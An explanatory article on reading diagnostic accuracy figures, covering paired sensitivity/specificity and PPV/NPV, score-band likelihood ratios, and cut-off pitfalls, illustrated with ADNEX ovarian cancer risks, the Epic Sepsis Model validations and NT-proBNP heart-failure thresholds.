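| ADNEX, study with magnetic resonance imaging | 98.5% and 63% | 88.6% | 90% | 88% |
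| ADNEX, study with magnetic resonance imaging | 98.5% and 63% | 99.5% | 47% | 8% |

Three of the predictions are within about three points of the observed value, one is 11 points too high, and one is 39 points too high. The worst error comes from a very distant cut-off, but distance does not reliably indicate how large the error will be. The prediction for a specificity of 88.6% is close to the observed value, even though it starts from a more distant cut-off than the failed prediction in the first row. Someone who has only the known sensitivity and specificity cannot tell whether the prediction will be good.

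A second cut-off helps a great deal because it gives a second point on each curve, from which the spread can be estimated. In the ADNEX table, the 10% and 31% rows imply that the malignant group's standard deviation is about three-quarters of the benign group's. Using that ratio lowers the predicted sensitivity at 90% specificity from 87% to 80%, which is four points above the observed value instead of 11. Rounding, or curves that are not exactly normal, could account for the remaining difference.

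Steinhauser et al. and Jones et al. apply the same idea to whole collections of studies. Their methods use every cut-off that each study reports and estimate the two curves directly. Most reviews of diagnostic tests have traditionally taken only one pair of sensitivity and specificity values from each study, even when the study reported more. In simulations by Steinhauser et al., versions that allowed the two groups to have different spreads performed better than versions that required equal spreads.

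### Which way the predictive values move

In the ADNEX table, PPV rises from 64% to 85% as the cut-off goes up, and NPV falls from 98% to 85%. Most tests behave this way, but these changes do not follow from counting alone, as the changes in sensitivity and specificity do. Raising the cut-off moves the lowest-scoring people in the positive group to the negative group. PPV rises only if the people who move have the condition less often than those who remain positive, and NPV falls only if they have it more often than those already in the negative group.

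Both conditions hold if the chance of disease increases steadily with the score. A well-calibrated risk meets this requirement by definition, since women with a predicted risk of 30% have cancer more often than women with a predicted risk of 20%. Shiu and Gatsonis prove that two normal curves with equal spread also meet it. If the spreads differ, PPV and NPV each reach a turning point and then move in the unexpected direction.

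The invented tests show both reversals. Suppose that 20% of the people tested have the condition. On the narrow test, PPV rises from 57% at a cut-off of 110 to 65% at 115, but falls to 48% at 125. People with the condition cluster around 115, so only 2.3% of them score above 125. Healthy people's scores are more spread out, and although only 0.6% of them score that high, there are four times as many healthy people among those tested.

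At the other end of the wide test's scale, raising the cut-off from 80 to 100 unexpectedly increases the NPV from 94% to 97%, because some people with the condition have unusually low scores. This can happen when a disease either raises or lowers a measurement. A severe infection, for example, can make the white blood cell count very high or very low.

Such reversals are probably uncommon at the cut-offs that doctors use. In the study of lymph node scans, Shiu and Gatsonis found the usual trade-off between PPV and NPV across the range of values that patients had. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* cites earlier work finding that ROC curves fitted to reliable data have no visible "hooks", stretches where the curve drops below the chance line. Marked reversals would produce hooks, so many of them may be a product of the normal-curve formula rather than a property of real tests.

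Small numbers can also cause a reversal. At a cut-off of 99.9%, ADNEX had a PPV of 100%, but the confidence interval ran from 2% to 100% because almost no women had a predicted risk that high. One benign tumour among them would have sharply lowered the PPV.

### What a PPV of 69% hides

The PPV is an average over everyone who tests positive, so it can be far from the chance of cancer in women near the cut-off. Wynants and colleagues reported a PPV of 69% for ADNEX at the 10% cut-off. This can be compared with the cancer rate in women who were only just positive, with predicted risks from 10% up to 20%, which can be calculated from their table.

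Take 10,000 women, of whom 4,100 have a malignant tumour and 5,900 a benign one. Moving the cut-off from 10% to 20% lowers sensitivity from 97% to 93%, so 4% of the women with malignant tumours, or 164, have risks in this band. Specificity rises from 70% to 80%, so 10% of the women with benign tumours, or 590, are in it as well. The share with cancer is therefore:

$$\frac{164}{164 + 590} = 22\%$$

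The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so small differences between them are imprecise. The sensitivity could have fallen by three to five points, and the specificity could have risen by nine to eleven. Across these ranges, the share with cancer was between 16% and 28%, still far below 69%.

The PPV is so much higher because it is an average over all the women who test positive, and most of them have a predicted risk far above the cut-off. Of the 5,747 positive women, about 3,700 have a predicted risk of 50% or more, and 84% of these have cancer.

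NPV has the same weakness for women just below the cut-off. At a cut-off of 20%, the NPV is 94%, and a woman with a predicted risk of 18% counts as negative. But only 78% of the women with risks from 10% up to 20% had a benign tumour. The NPV is higher because it also includes many women with risks near zero, so it gives her more reassurance than her own result justifies.

### Likelihood ratios for score bands

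A doctor can avoid this averaging by dividing the scores into several bands and calculating a likelihood ratio for each. The likelihood ratio of a band is the share of people with the condition whose scores fall in it, divided by the share of people without the condition whose scores do. *On the information hidden in a classifier distribution* gives a formula that needs only the sensitivity and specificity at the two ends of the band. For a band from a lower cut-off *a* up to a higher cut-off *b*:

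$$LR_{a \text{ to } b} = \frac{Se_a - Se_b}{Sp_b - Sp_a}$$

This ratio multiplies the odds of disease just as the likelihood ratio of a positive result does. For ADNEX risks from 10% up to 20%, the ratio is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4. The odds before the test were 41 to 59, or 0.69, and multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.28, which is a probability of 22% again. The same calculation for every band in the ADNEX table gives these results:

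| Predicted risk | Share of malignant tumours | Share of benign tumours | Likelihood ratio | Women in the band with cancer | Range allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 2% | 61% | 0.03 | 2% | 2% to 3% |
| 6% to 10% | 1% | 9% | 0.1 | 7% | 0% to 15% |
| 10% to 20% | 4% | 10% | 0.4 | 22% | 16% to 28% |
| 20% to 31% | 5% | 5% | 1.0 | 41% | 31% to 52% |
| 31% to 41% | 5% | 3% | 1.7 | 54% | 40% to 68% |
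| 41% to 50% | 7% | 2% | 3.5 | 71% | 58% to 85% |
| 50% or more | 76% | 10% | 7.6 | 84% | 83% to 85% |

With a single cut-off of 10%, every woman who tests positive has the same likelihood ratio, 0.97 / 0.30, or about 3.2. For a woman with a predicted risk of 15%, this ratio would roughly triple the odds of cancer. But the ratio for her own risk band is 0.4, so her result lowers her probability of cancer from 41% to 22%. She is still right to consider extensive surgery if her decision threshold is 10%, since her risk is still above it. A positive result indicates which action the rule recommends and need not be evidence of cancer.

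The bands also provide a rough check on calibration. Among women with a predicted risk of 41% to 50%, for example, at least 58% had cancer, even after allowing for rounding. ADNEX seems to have underestimated risk in the middle bands, although these contain few women, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Band ratios are especially useful for tests that do not produce a probability. In the blood sugar example, Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh assume that 10% of people have diabetes and compare three ways of reading a result:

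| Result | Likelihood ratio | Chance of diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 98 or higher | 12 | 57% |
| Exactly 98 | 2.68 | 23% |
| From 93 to 98 | 1.17 | 12% |

A result of exactly 98 counts as positive, but only 23% of people with that result have diabetes, compared with 57% of all people who test positive (the PPV). The two percentages come from different likelihood ratios, which Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh point out that authors have repeatedly confused. On an ROC curve, the ratio for all positive results is the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to the point for the cut-off. The ratio for one exact value is the slope of the curve itself at that point, which is usually much flatter than the line. The ratio for a band of results is the slope of the straight line between the points for its two ends.

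Rheumatologists can use the same method with antibody tests. *Autoantibodies in Rheumatoid Arthritis* reports a likelihood ratio of 12.46 for any positive anti-CCP result, based on 37 studies. A separate study divided the results into three bands and found a ratio of 27.7 for the highest. If a patient has a 10% chance of rheumatoid arthritis before the test, the overall ratio raises it to 58% and the ratio for the highest band raises it to 75%. This comparison is only approximate because the two ratios come from different patients. The highest band is also not always more informative. For rheumatoid factor, another antibody linked to the disease, its ratio was 4.8, almost the same as the 4.86 for all positive results.

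Narrower bands need more data. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh note that a ratio for an exact value is very hard to estimate without a large database, because a study yields a limited number of points rather than a smooth curve. Wider bands give steadier ratios but bring back some of the averaging that bands are meant to avoid. Readers can calculate ratios only for bands bounded by cut-offs that the study reports, so a paper that reports a single cut-off allows only two bands, positive and negative.

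If a model is well calibrated, a woman with a predicted risk of 12% can use that number as her risk of cancer. Scores on the Risk of Malignancy Index are not probabilities, but the 2020 validation in 4,905 women related them to risk by plotting the frequency of cancer against the score. A score of 200, which many hospitals use as a cut-off, corresponded to an average cancer risk of 45% to 50%. Using a decision threshold that high with a well-calibrated model would mean accepting only about one false positive for each cancer found.

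## Why should these figures be reported in pairs?

A single figure can make a useless rule look excellent, even in a study that states its cut-off. A hospital that called every patient positive without examining them would have a sensitivity of 100%, because nobody with the condition would test negative. If it called every patient negative instead, and 1% of them had the condition, its NPV would be 99%.

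The partner figure reveals the problem when a test calls everyone positive or everyone negative. If everyone is called positive, the specificity is 0%. If everyone is called negative, there are no positive results, so the PPV is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### What guessing would score

Suppose a hospital picks 30% of its patients at random and calls them positive. It will pick about 30% of the patients with the condition and about 30% of those without it, so its sensitivity is about 30% and its specificity about 70%. The PPV equals the prevalence, and the NPV equals the share of patients without the condition. Whatever share the hospital picks, sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, and so do PPV and NPV.

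A rule that beats guessing has sums above 100%. Write *TP*, *FP*, *FN* and *TN* for the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Then:

$$Se + Sp - 1 = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{(TP + FN)(TN + FP)}$$

$$PPV + NPV - 1 = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{(TP + FP)(TN + FN)}$$

Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is the Youden index. Positive predictive value plus negative predictive value minus 1 is the difference between the chance of disease after a positive result and the chance after a negative one. Calculated from the same two-by-two table, the two quantities have the same numerator, so a rule that beats guessing on one also beats it on the other. A reader who has either pair of figures can therefore check whether the rule beats guessing without knowing the prevalence, but a reader who has only one figure can't.

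Some tests in clinical use are barely better than chance. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) discusses the O'Brien test, a physical examination for a tear in the rim of cartilage around the shoulder socket. The test's pooled sensitivity is 66% and its pooled specificity is 36%. These add up to 102%, compared with 100% for a test no better than chance. At a prevalence of 6%, the lowest in the literature the paper cites, the NPV is still 94%, mainly because 94% of these patients have no tear.

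### The Michigan study of a sepsis alert

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the electronic health record software that Epic sells to hospitals. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

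The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The researchers identified it from federal surveillance criteria and from diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert. Their published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
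|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 6 or more (alert) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score below 6 (no alert) | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33%, the specificity 83%, the PPV 12% and the NPV 95%. Because 93% of all patients did not develop sepsis, a model that never issued an alert would have had an NPV of 93%. Patients without an alert had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, only slightly below the 6.6% for all patients. A hospital could still promote the model by truthfully advertising that 95% of patients without an alert did not develop sepsis.

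The specificity of 83% is also misleading without the sensitivity, which was 33%. The two add up to 116%, and guessing would give 100%, so the model was only slightly better than guessing. It found 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709. Flagging the same number of hospital stays at random would have found about 463 cases.

The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic. Readers can misinterpret the AUC too. In *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which helped to fund the research, described the model as 63% effective at detecting sepsis early. But the AUC measures how well the scores rank patients, and the model detected 33% of cases.

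Another percentage from the study depends heavily on its denominator. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time, which the researchers reported as 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Doctors had treated most of those cases promptly without the model's help. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 cases the model missed received timely antibiotics, so about 684 did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of roughly 867 cases with late treatment, or 21%. That is three times the published percentage, but the hospital would have had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find each of these 183.

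### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the study's set-up was hypothetical and its cut-off low. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that such a cut-off would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one with fewer false positives. However, the cut-off of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* confirms that the hospital used it for its own alerts.

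A higher cut-off would have reduced the 6,128 false alarms, but it could not have raised the sensitivity above 33%. A lower cut-off would have caught more cases but triggered alerts for more than 18% of patients. Epic's reply therefore addresses only one of the two figures, and the other would stay as bad or get worse.

The definition of sepsis better explains the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave this explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic built the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh thought this definition was less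 useful to hospitals and patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

When Epic itself released a new version a year later, it told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis has no single accepted definition (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). It said the new model used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when the company developed its first model. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and evidence of organ dysfunction.

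### Has the new version done better?

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set each system's cut-off to give 60% sensitivity, which makes the other figures easier to compare. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the same version on 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation.

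| Health system | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Share without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, original version | 6 | 33% | 83% | 12% | 95% | 93.4% |
| Michigan, new version | 14 | 60% | 83% | 13% | 98% | 95.9% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 60% | 88% | 26% | 97% | 93.6% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 60% | 94% | 25% | 99% | 96.5% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 60% | 96% | 20% | 99% | 98.2% |
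| Tufts Medicine | 25 | 62% | 88% | 14.5% | 98.5% | 96.7% |

In Michigan, sensitivity nearly doubled and specificity stayed the same, but the PPV rose only from 12% to 13%. Someone who looked only at the PPV would therefore see almost no progress. It barely changed because fewer patients in the later study had sepsis. At the earlier prevalence, a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83% would give a PPV of 20%. The comparison is loose because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients at 60% sensitivity, which is a fairer test. The PPV was 7% to 14% with the original version and 13% to 26% with the new one.

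The sensitivity of 60% excludes some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model detected about 42% of all sepsis cases there before onset.

Tuttle and colleagues found a subtler fault in how researchers usually form the pair. For patients who developed sepsis, the standard method takes the highest score in a set period before it began (eight hours in their study). For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole hospital stay. The sensitivity and specificity each make sense alone, but they cover different lengths of time and do not describe the same decision. When the researchers instead checked the scores every hour and assessed whether sepsis followed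 within eight hours, the PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, raising the number of false alerts for every true one from six to 24. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

The definition of sepsis also matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. Of these visits, 2.9% met Sepsis-3 and 1.2% met the definition the US government uses to judge hospital quality. The AUC was higher for the government definition (0.94) than for Sepsis-3 (0.89). But at every cut-off, an alert was more likely to be correct under Sepsis-3, because more patients met it.

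### Do sensitive tests rule out and specific tests rule in?

Medical students learn two mnemonics that can lead them to look at one figure at a time. "SNOUT" means that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules the disease out, and "SPIN" means that a positive result on a highly specific test rules it in. The reasoning behind SNOUT is that a highly sensitive test is rarely negative in someone who has the disease.

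The trouble is that the test may rarely be negative in anyone. Suppose that 40% of a clinic's patients have a condition. The table shows the NPV of a test with 95% sensitivity and the PPV of a different test with 95% specificity, as the partner figure gets worse:

| Partner figure | NPV when sensitivity is 95% | PPV when specificity is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 93% |
| 50% | 94% | 87% |
| 20% | 86% | 73% |
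| 5% | 60% | 40% |

In the bottom row, both tests are equivalent to guessing. The NPV of 60% equals the share of patients without the condition, and the PPV of 40% equals the share with it. When the "sensitive" test has a specificity of 20%, one in seven patients who test negative still has the condition.

The likelihood ratios explain the pattern because each depends on both sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*). The ratio for a positive result is *Se* / (1 − *Sp*), and the ratio for a negative result is (1 − *Se*) / *Sp*. The mnemonics work tolerably well if the other figure is moderate. For example, ADNEX at 10% has a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 64.3%, which give a negative likelihood ratio of 0.07, so a negative result is strong evidence against cancer. But *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* warns that many screening tests have low sensitivity, low specificity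 or both.

SPIN fails for the original sepsis model. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, again with a cut-off of 6. Within a six-hour window, the specificity was 95.3%, so by the mnemonic an alert should rule sepsis in. But the sensitivity was 14.7%, so the positive likelihood ratio was only about 3. If 4% of patients had sepsis, an alert would be correct about 12% of the time. With the same specificity and a sensitivity of 90%, it would be correct 44% of the time.

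Prevalence can make the mnemonics misleading even when sensitivity and specificity are balanced. Baeyens and colleagues calculate that if 80% of patients have a condition, a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an NPV of 50%, so a patient with a negative result is as likely to have the condition as not. They recommend that clinicians abandon both mnemonics.

### How well do clinicians read these figures?

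Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) reviewed 24 studies in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* and concluded that health professionals understand the common measures of test accuracy poorly. In five of the studies, clinicians estimated the chance of disease better when they saw natural frequencies, which are counts of people, instead of probabilities.

The Michigan results can be restated as natural frequencies. Out of 1,000 hospital stays, 66 involved sepsis. The model issued an alert in 181 stays, 22 of which involved sepsis, and no alert in the other 819, 44 of which involved sepsis. A reader can work out all four figures and the prevalence from these counts, which may be part of why the format helps.

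Better teaching may not reach the doctors who need it most. *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues, 2015) reports an online randomised trial of ways to present test accuracy, with an optional tutorial. The odds of a doctor opening the tutorial were 18% higher for each question about test accuracy they answered correctly.

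The case for reporting these figures in pairs depends on the arithmetic, which is solid, and on the plausible but weaker assumption that doctors will use the second figure if they have it. The popularity of the mnemonics SNOUT and SPIN is a reason to doubt that assumption, since both teach doctors to ignore the second figure. A comparison of natural frequencies with probabilities does not test whether doctors decide better with two figures than with one.

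### Which pair matters more?

The economist Charles Manski argues in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) that sensitivity and specificity do not inform clinical decisions at all, because they are calculated for patients whose diagnosis is already known, whereas a doctor starts from a test result. He quotes the statisticians Altman and Bland, who made the same point in 1994.

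He thinks sensitivity and specificity remain in use partly because they are easier to measure. To estimate predictive values directly, researchers need both the test result and the true diagnosis for a representative sample of patients. The true diagnosis is usually hard to establish, which is why the test is needed. But researchers can often establish it in special groups, such as patients already in a specialist clinic, so they measure sensitivity and specificity there and assume the values hold elsewhere.

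The best argument for reporting sensitivity and specificity is that a hospital can combine them with its own prevalence through Bayes' rule, whereas a published PPV depends on the prevalence in the study that produced it. Manski accepts this method but points out that prevalence is often uncertain too, so he recommends calculating a range of PPVs. For example, the original sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, so a hospital that knows only that its prevalence is between 4% and 7% can conclude that the PPV is between 7% and 13%.

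The range is correct only if sensitivity and specificity really do carry over. Baeyens and colleagues doubt this for shoulder tests, because surgeons try them on patients whom other doctors have already screened, and this makes the tests look better than they are in general practice. The sepsis model shows how large the error can be, even within the same hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues broke down their results by age, always with a cut-off of 25:

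| Age | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% | 99.5% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% | 98.8% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% | 96.5% |

Suppose a doctor took the sensitivity and specificity from the youngest group and applied them to the oldest, using the correct prevalence of 7%. Bayes' rule would give a PPV of 77%, but the real one was 13.7%. The youngest group's PPV of 22.9%, unadjusted, would have been closer. The oldest patients had sepsis ten times as often, which by itself would have raised the PPV, but they also had many more false alarms, which lowered it by more.

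Manski is right that a doctor needs to know the chance of disease in patients like the one being treated. The overall PPV of 14.5% is a poor estimate of that chance for a 25-year-old. But whoever runs a sepsis programme also needs the sensitivity, because in the youngest group the NPV was 99.5% even though the model missed almost two-thirds of the cases. A study of a representative group of patients can report both pairs from the same table. Researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately have to choose between the pairs, because they set the prevalence themselves and any PPV they calculate would reflect that decision.

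### What a pair leaves out

Sensitivity and specificity do not measure how common the condition is. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* gives the example of an HIV test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In a general population where 0.24% of people have HIV, only about 14% of positive results are correct. Among people in Brazil who inject drugs, 23.1% of whom have HIV, the same sensitivity and specificity imply that about 95% are correct.

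PPV and NPV depend on prevalence, but a reader cannot calculate the prevalence from them alone. It must lie between 1 − NPV and the PPV, and its exact value depends on the proportion of people who test positive, as does the sensitivity. For example, two alerts could both have a PPV of 12% and an NPV of 95%. If the first flags 10% of patients, the prevalence is 5.7% and the sensitivity is 21%. If the second flags 50%, the prevalence is 8.5% and the sensitivity is 71%. A reader who knows the prevalence and either pair of figures (PPV and NPV, or sensitivity and specificity) can calculate the other pair.

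No combination of these numbers shows how bad each kind of error is. In the Michigan study, the chance of sepsis was 12.1% after an alert and 5.4% without one. If doctors must treat all patients in each group alike, the alert should change what they do only when their decision threshold, the chance of sepsis at which they would act, lies between those two values. A quick bedside check might have a threshold of 2%, so every patient should have it, with or without an alert. A treatment with serious side effects might have a threshold of 20%, so an alert alone would not justify it. The alert would be useful for an action with a threshold of about 10%. Net benefit, unlike a pair of percentages, takes the decision threshold into account.

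## What goes wrong when figures from one cut-off are used at another?

Some tests have more than one guideline cut-off, either because expert bodies disagree or because doctors use the test for different purposes. A doctor may then remember a figure, such as the sensitivity, but forget which cut-off it came from. This can happen with a blood test for heart failure and with FIT, the stool test for bowel cancer. Large studies of both tests report accuracy at several cut-offs, so we can calculate how big the errors would be. There is much less evidence that such errors have harmed patients.

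### Two guideline cut-offs for heart failure

Heart failure means the heart does not pump blood as well as it should. Its main symptoms are breathlessness, exhaustion and swollen ankles, which all have many other causes. A strained heart releases hormones called natriuretic peptides, so GPs measure one of these, BNP, or a related fragment, NT-proBNP, to decide who needs a heart ultrasound and a specialist's opinion. The European Society of Cardiology recommends referral from an NT-proBNP level of 125 picograms per millilitre (pg/mL), and NICE from 400 pg/mL.

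Taylor, Ordóñez-Mena and colleagues (2023), in *Natriuretic peptide testing and heart failure diagnosis in primary care*, compared the two cut-offs in the records of 229,580 patients in England aged 45 or over whose GPs had ordered one of the two tests between 2004 and 2018. Of the 155,347 tested for NT-proBNP, 14,585 (9.4%) were diagnosed with heart failure within six months.

| | 125 pg/mL (European) | 400 pg/mL (NICE) |
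|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.6% | 81.7% |
| Specificity | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| PPV | 16.4% | 30.0% |
| NPV | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| Patients at or above the cut-off | 84,166 | 39,701 |
| False positives | 70,365 | 27,788 |
| Missed cases | 784 | 2,672 |

Raising the cut-off from 125 to 400 lowers the NPV by only about one percentage point, but the number of missed cases more than triples. This is because the chance of heart failure after a negative result roughly doubles, from 1.1% to 2.3%, and 62% more people get a negative result. The NPV reflects the higher chance of heart failure but not the larger number of negative results.

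Taylor and colleagues conclude that the test reliably rules out heart failure at both cut-offs, and that NICE's cut-off initially misses one case in five. Both statements are fair, but someone who read only the two NPVs might think the choice of cut-off hardly mattered.

An English GP who refers patients at 400 but remembers the sensitivity of 94.6% at 125 would expect to miss about five of every 100 cases and would instead miss 18. A hospital manager could make the opposite mistake by still planning for a PPV of 30% after the hospital moved from 400 to 125. The clinic would expect 30 diagnoses from every 100 referrals and get 16. Referrals would also more than double. The lower cut-off adds 44,465 referrals and finds 1,888 more cases, or about 24 extra referrals for each extra case.

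A reader can also combine a sensitivity and a specificity that don't occur together at any cut-off. Suppose someone took the sensitivity at 125 and the specificity at 400 because each is the higher of the two values. At this study's prevalence, Bayes' rule would then give a PPV of 33%, which is higher than the PPV at either cut-off.

### A result of 300

A patient with an NT-proBNP of 300 pg/mL is negative by NICE's cut-off and positive by the European one. A doctor who relied on the NPV at 400 would put the chance of heart failure at 2.3%, and a doctor who relied on the PPV at 125 would put it at 16.4%. Both figures are averages over much wider ranges of results. Subtracting the published counts at one cut-off from those at the next gives the share for each band:

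| NT-proBNP (pg/mL) | Patients | Patients with heart failure | Share with heart failure | Share of those cases diagnosed within two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 125 | 71,181 | 784 | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| 125 to 399 | 44,465 | 1,888 | 4.2% | 24.8% |
| 400 to 2,000 | 28,603 | 6,239 | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Above 2,000 | 11,098 | 5,674 | 51.1% | 44.9% |

About 4% of people between the two cut-offs had heart failure, so the first doctor's estimate is too low by nearly half and the second doctor's is four times too high.

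The last column comes closest to evidence of harm in this study. Patients with heart failure whose results fell between the cut-offs were less likely to get a quick diagnosis than patients above 400. If their GPs followed NICE, they did not go through the normal referral route, and some probably got a diagnosis only after an emergency admission. But sicker patients tend to have higher NT-proBNP and might have been diagnosed faster under any cut-off. The records also cannot show whether a doctor ever quoted the wrong figure. Any delay the cut-off caused came from NICE's choice of 400, not from anyone misreading the statistics.

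NICE's cut-off may also have affected the figures. Researchers did not scan every patient, so they counted people as free of heart failure if no diagnosis appeared in their records within six months. Some people with results between 125 and 400 may have had heart failure that nobody investigated. The true share with heart failure in that band could therefore be above 4.2%, and the true sensitivity at 400 could be below 81.7%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their sensitivities may be too high for this reason.

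### The same number on a related test

Laboratories report BNP and NT-proBNP in the same unit, but the cut-offs differ. NICE recommends referral from 100 pg/mL for BNP and from 400 pg/mL for NT-proBNP. For BNP, a result above 400 means a specialist should see the patient within two weeks. Among the 74,233 patients who had a BNP test, that higher cut-off had a sensitivity of 44.6%. A doctor who saw "400" and recalled the 81.7% sensitivity for NT-proBNP would think the BNP cut-off detected about four in five cases, when it detected fewer than half.

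Emergency departments use another pair of cut-offs, ruling out sudden heart failure below 100 for BNP and below 300 for NT-proBNP. Taylor and colleagues found a lower sensitivity for NT-proBNP at 400 than an earlier review of hospital studies found at 300. They point out that the lower cut-off would be expected to give a higher sensitivity, and that the test also works better in patients with more severe symptoms.

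Taylor and colleagues are less careful when comparing their results with a 2018 review, which pooled the primary care studies of BNP and found a sensitivity of 95% at 100 pg/mL. They call this very similar to their own result, but their sensitivity at 100 pg/mL was 88.5%, below the review's confidence interval of 90% to 98%. Their sensitivity at the European cut-off of 35 pg/mL was 96.9%. The description may only be loose wording, and it affected no patient, but a reader who did not check the table would get the wrong sensitivity for NICE's cut-off.

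### Cut-offs that rise with age

NT-proBNP increases with age even in healthy people. In one German study, 27% of apparently healthy men aged 65 or over, and 45% of the women, had a level above 125. In 2023 the Heart Failure Association, a branch of the European Society of Cardiology, therefore proposed three cut-offs: 125 for people under 50, 250 for those aged 50 to 74, and 500 from the age of 75. Taylor, Taylor and colleagues, in *Age-adjusted natriuretic peptide thresholds for a new diagnosis of heart failure*, tested the proposal on the same 155,347 patients:

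| Age | Cut-off (pg/mL) | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 125 | 3.8% | 83.5% | 77.6% | 13.0% | 99.2% |
| 50 to 74 | 250 | 9.8% | 88.5% | 67.8% | 23.1% | 98.2% |
| 75 or over | 500 | 17.5% | 84.4% | 63.5% | 32.8% | 95.0% |

The abstract presents all three sensitivities as reductions from the 94.6% at a single cut-off of 125. But the youngest group's cut-off is still 125, so their sensitivity was already 83.5% under the single cut-off. The overall figure was higher because most patients with heart failure were older and had higher levels. The study included nobody under 45, so "under 50" means 45 to 49, and a GP should be wary of applying these figures to a patient of 30.

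The gains and losses from the age-adjusted cut-offs depend on which cut-off they replace. The newer study compares them with a cut-off of 125 for everyone, and on that comparison they miss 1,073 more cases and avoid 27,508 false positives. This is the right comparison for a country that refers patients at 125, but England refers at NICE's cut-off of 400. The same study's tables show that, compared with 400, the age-adjusted cut-offs would find 815 more cases but produce 15,069 more false positives. An English commissioner who adopted them to relieve busy clinics, relying on the published reduction in false positives, would get about 40% more referrals.

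Taylor and colleagues describe the saving as an 18% reduction in unnecessary referrals, but the 27,508 referrals avoided equal 18% of the number of people tested. The reduction in unnecessary referrals is 39%, since 70,365 were made at the 125 cut-off.

Body weight also matters, because people with obesity tend to have lower NT-proBNP, even when they have heart failure. Among patients with heart failure, the median was 1,881 pg/mL at a healthy weight and 792 pg/mL at a body mass index of 40 or more. The Heart Failure Association suggests lowering the cut-off by 25%, 30% or 40%, depending on the degree of obesity, so a 60-year-old in the heaviest group would have a cut-off of 150 pg/mL instead of 250. The association based these reductions on expert consensus, but in the English data they brought sensitivity back to about the level in the whole cohort. In underweight patients the problem is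 low specificity, which was below 30% at a cut-off of 125 pg/mL.

The newer study gives a single cut-off of 125 for the European and American guidelines and 400 for NICE. NICE wants specialists to see patients above 400 within six weeks, and those above 2,000 within two weeks. The study also mentions two proposals whose cut-offs vary with age. Under these five schemes, the cut-off for a 65-year-old woman of healthy weight could be 75, 125, 175, 250 or 400.

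### One stool test for two purposes

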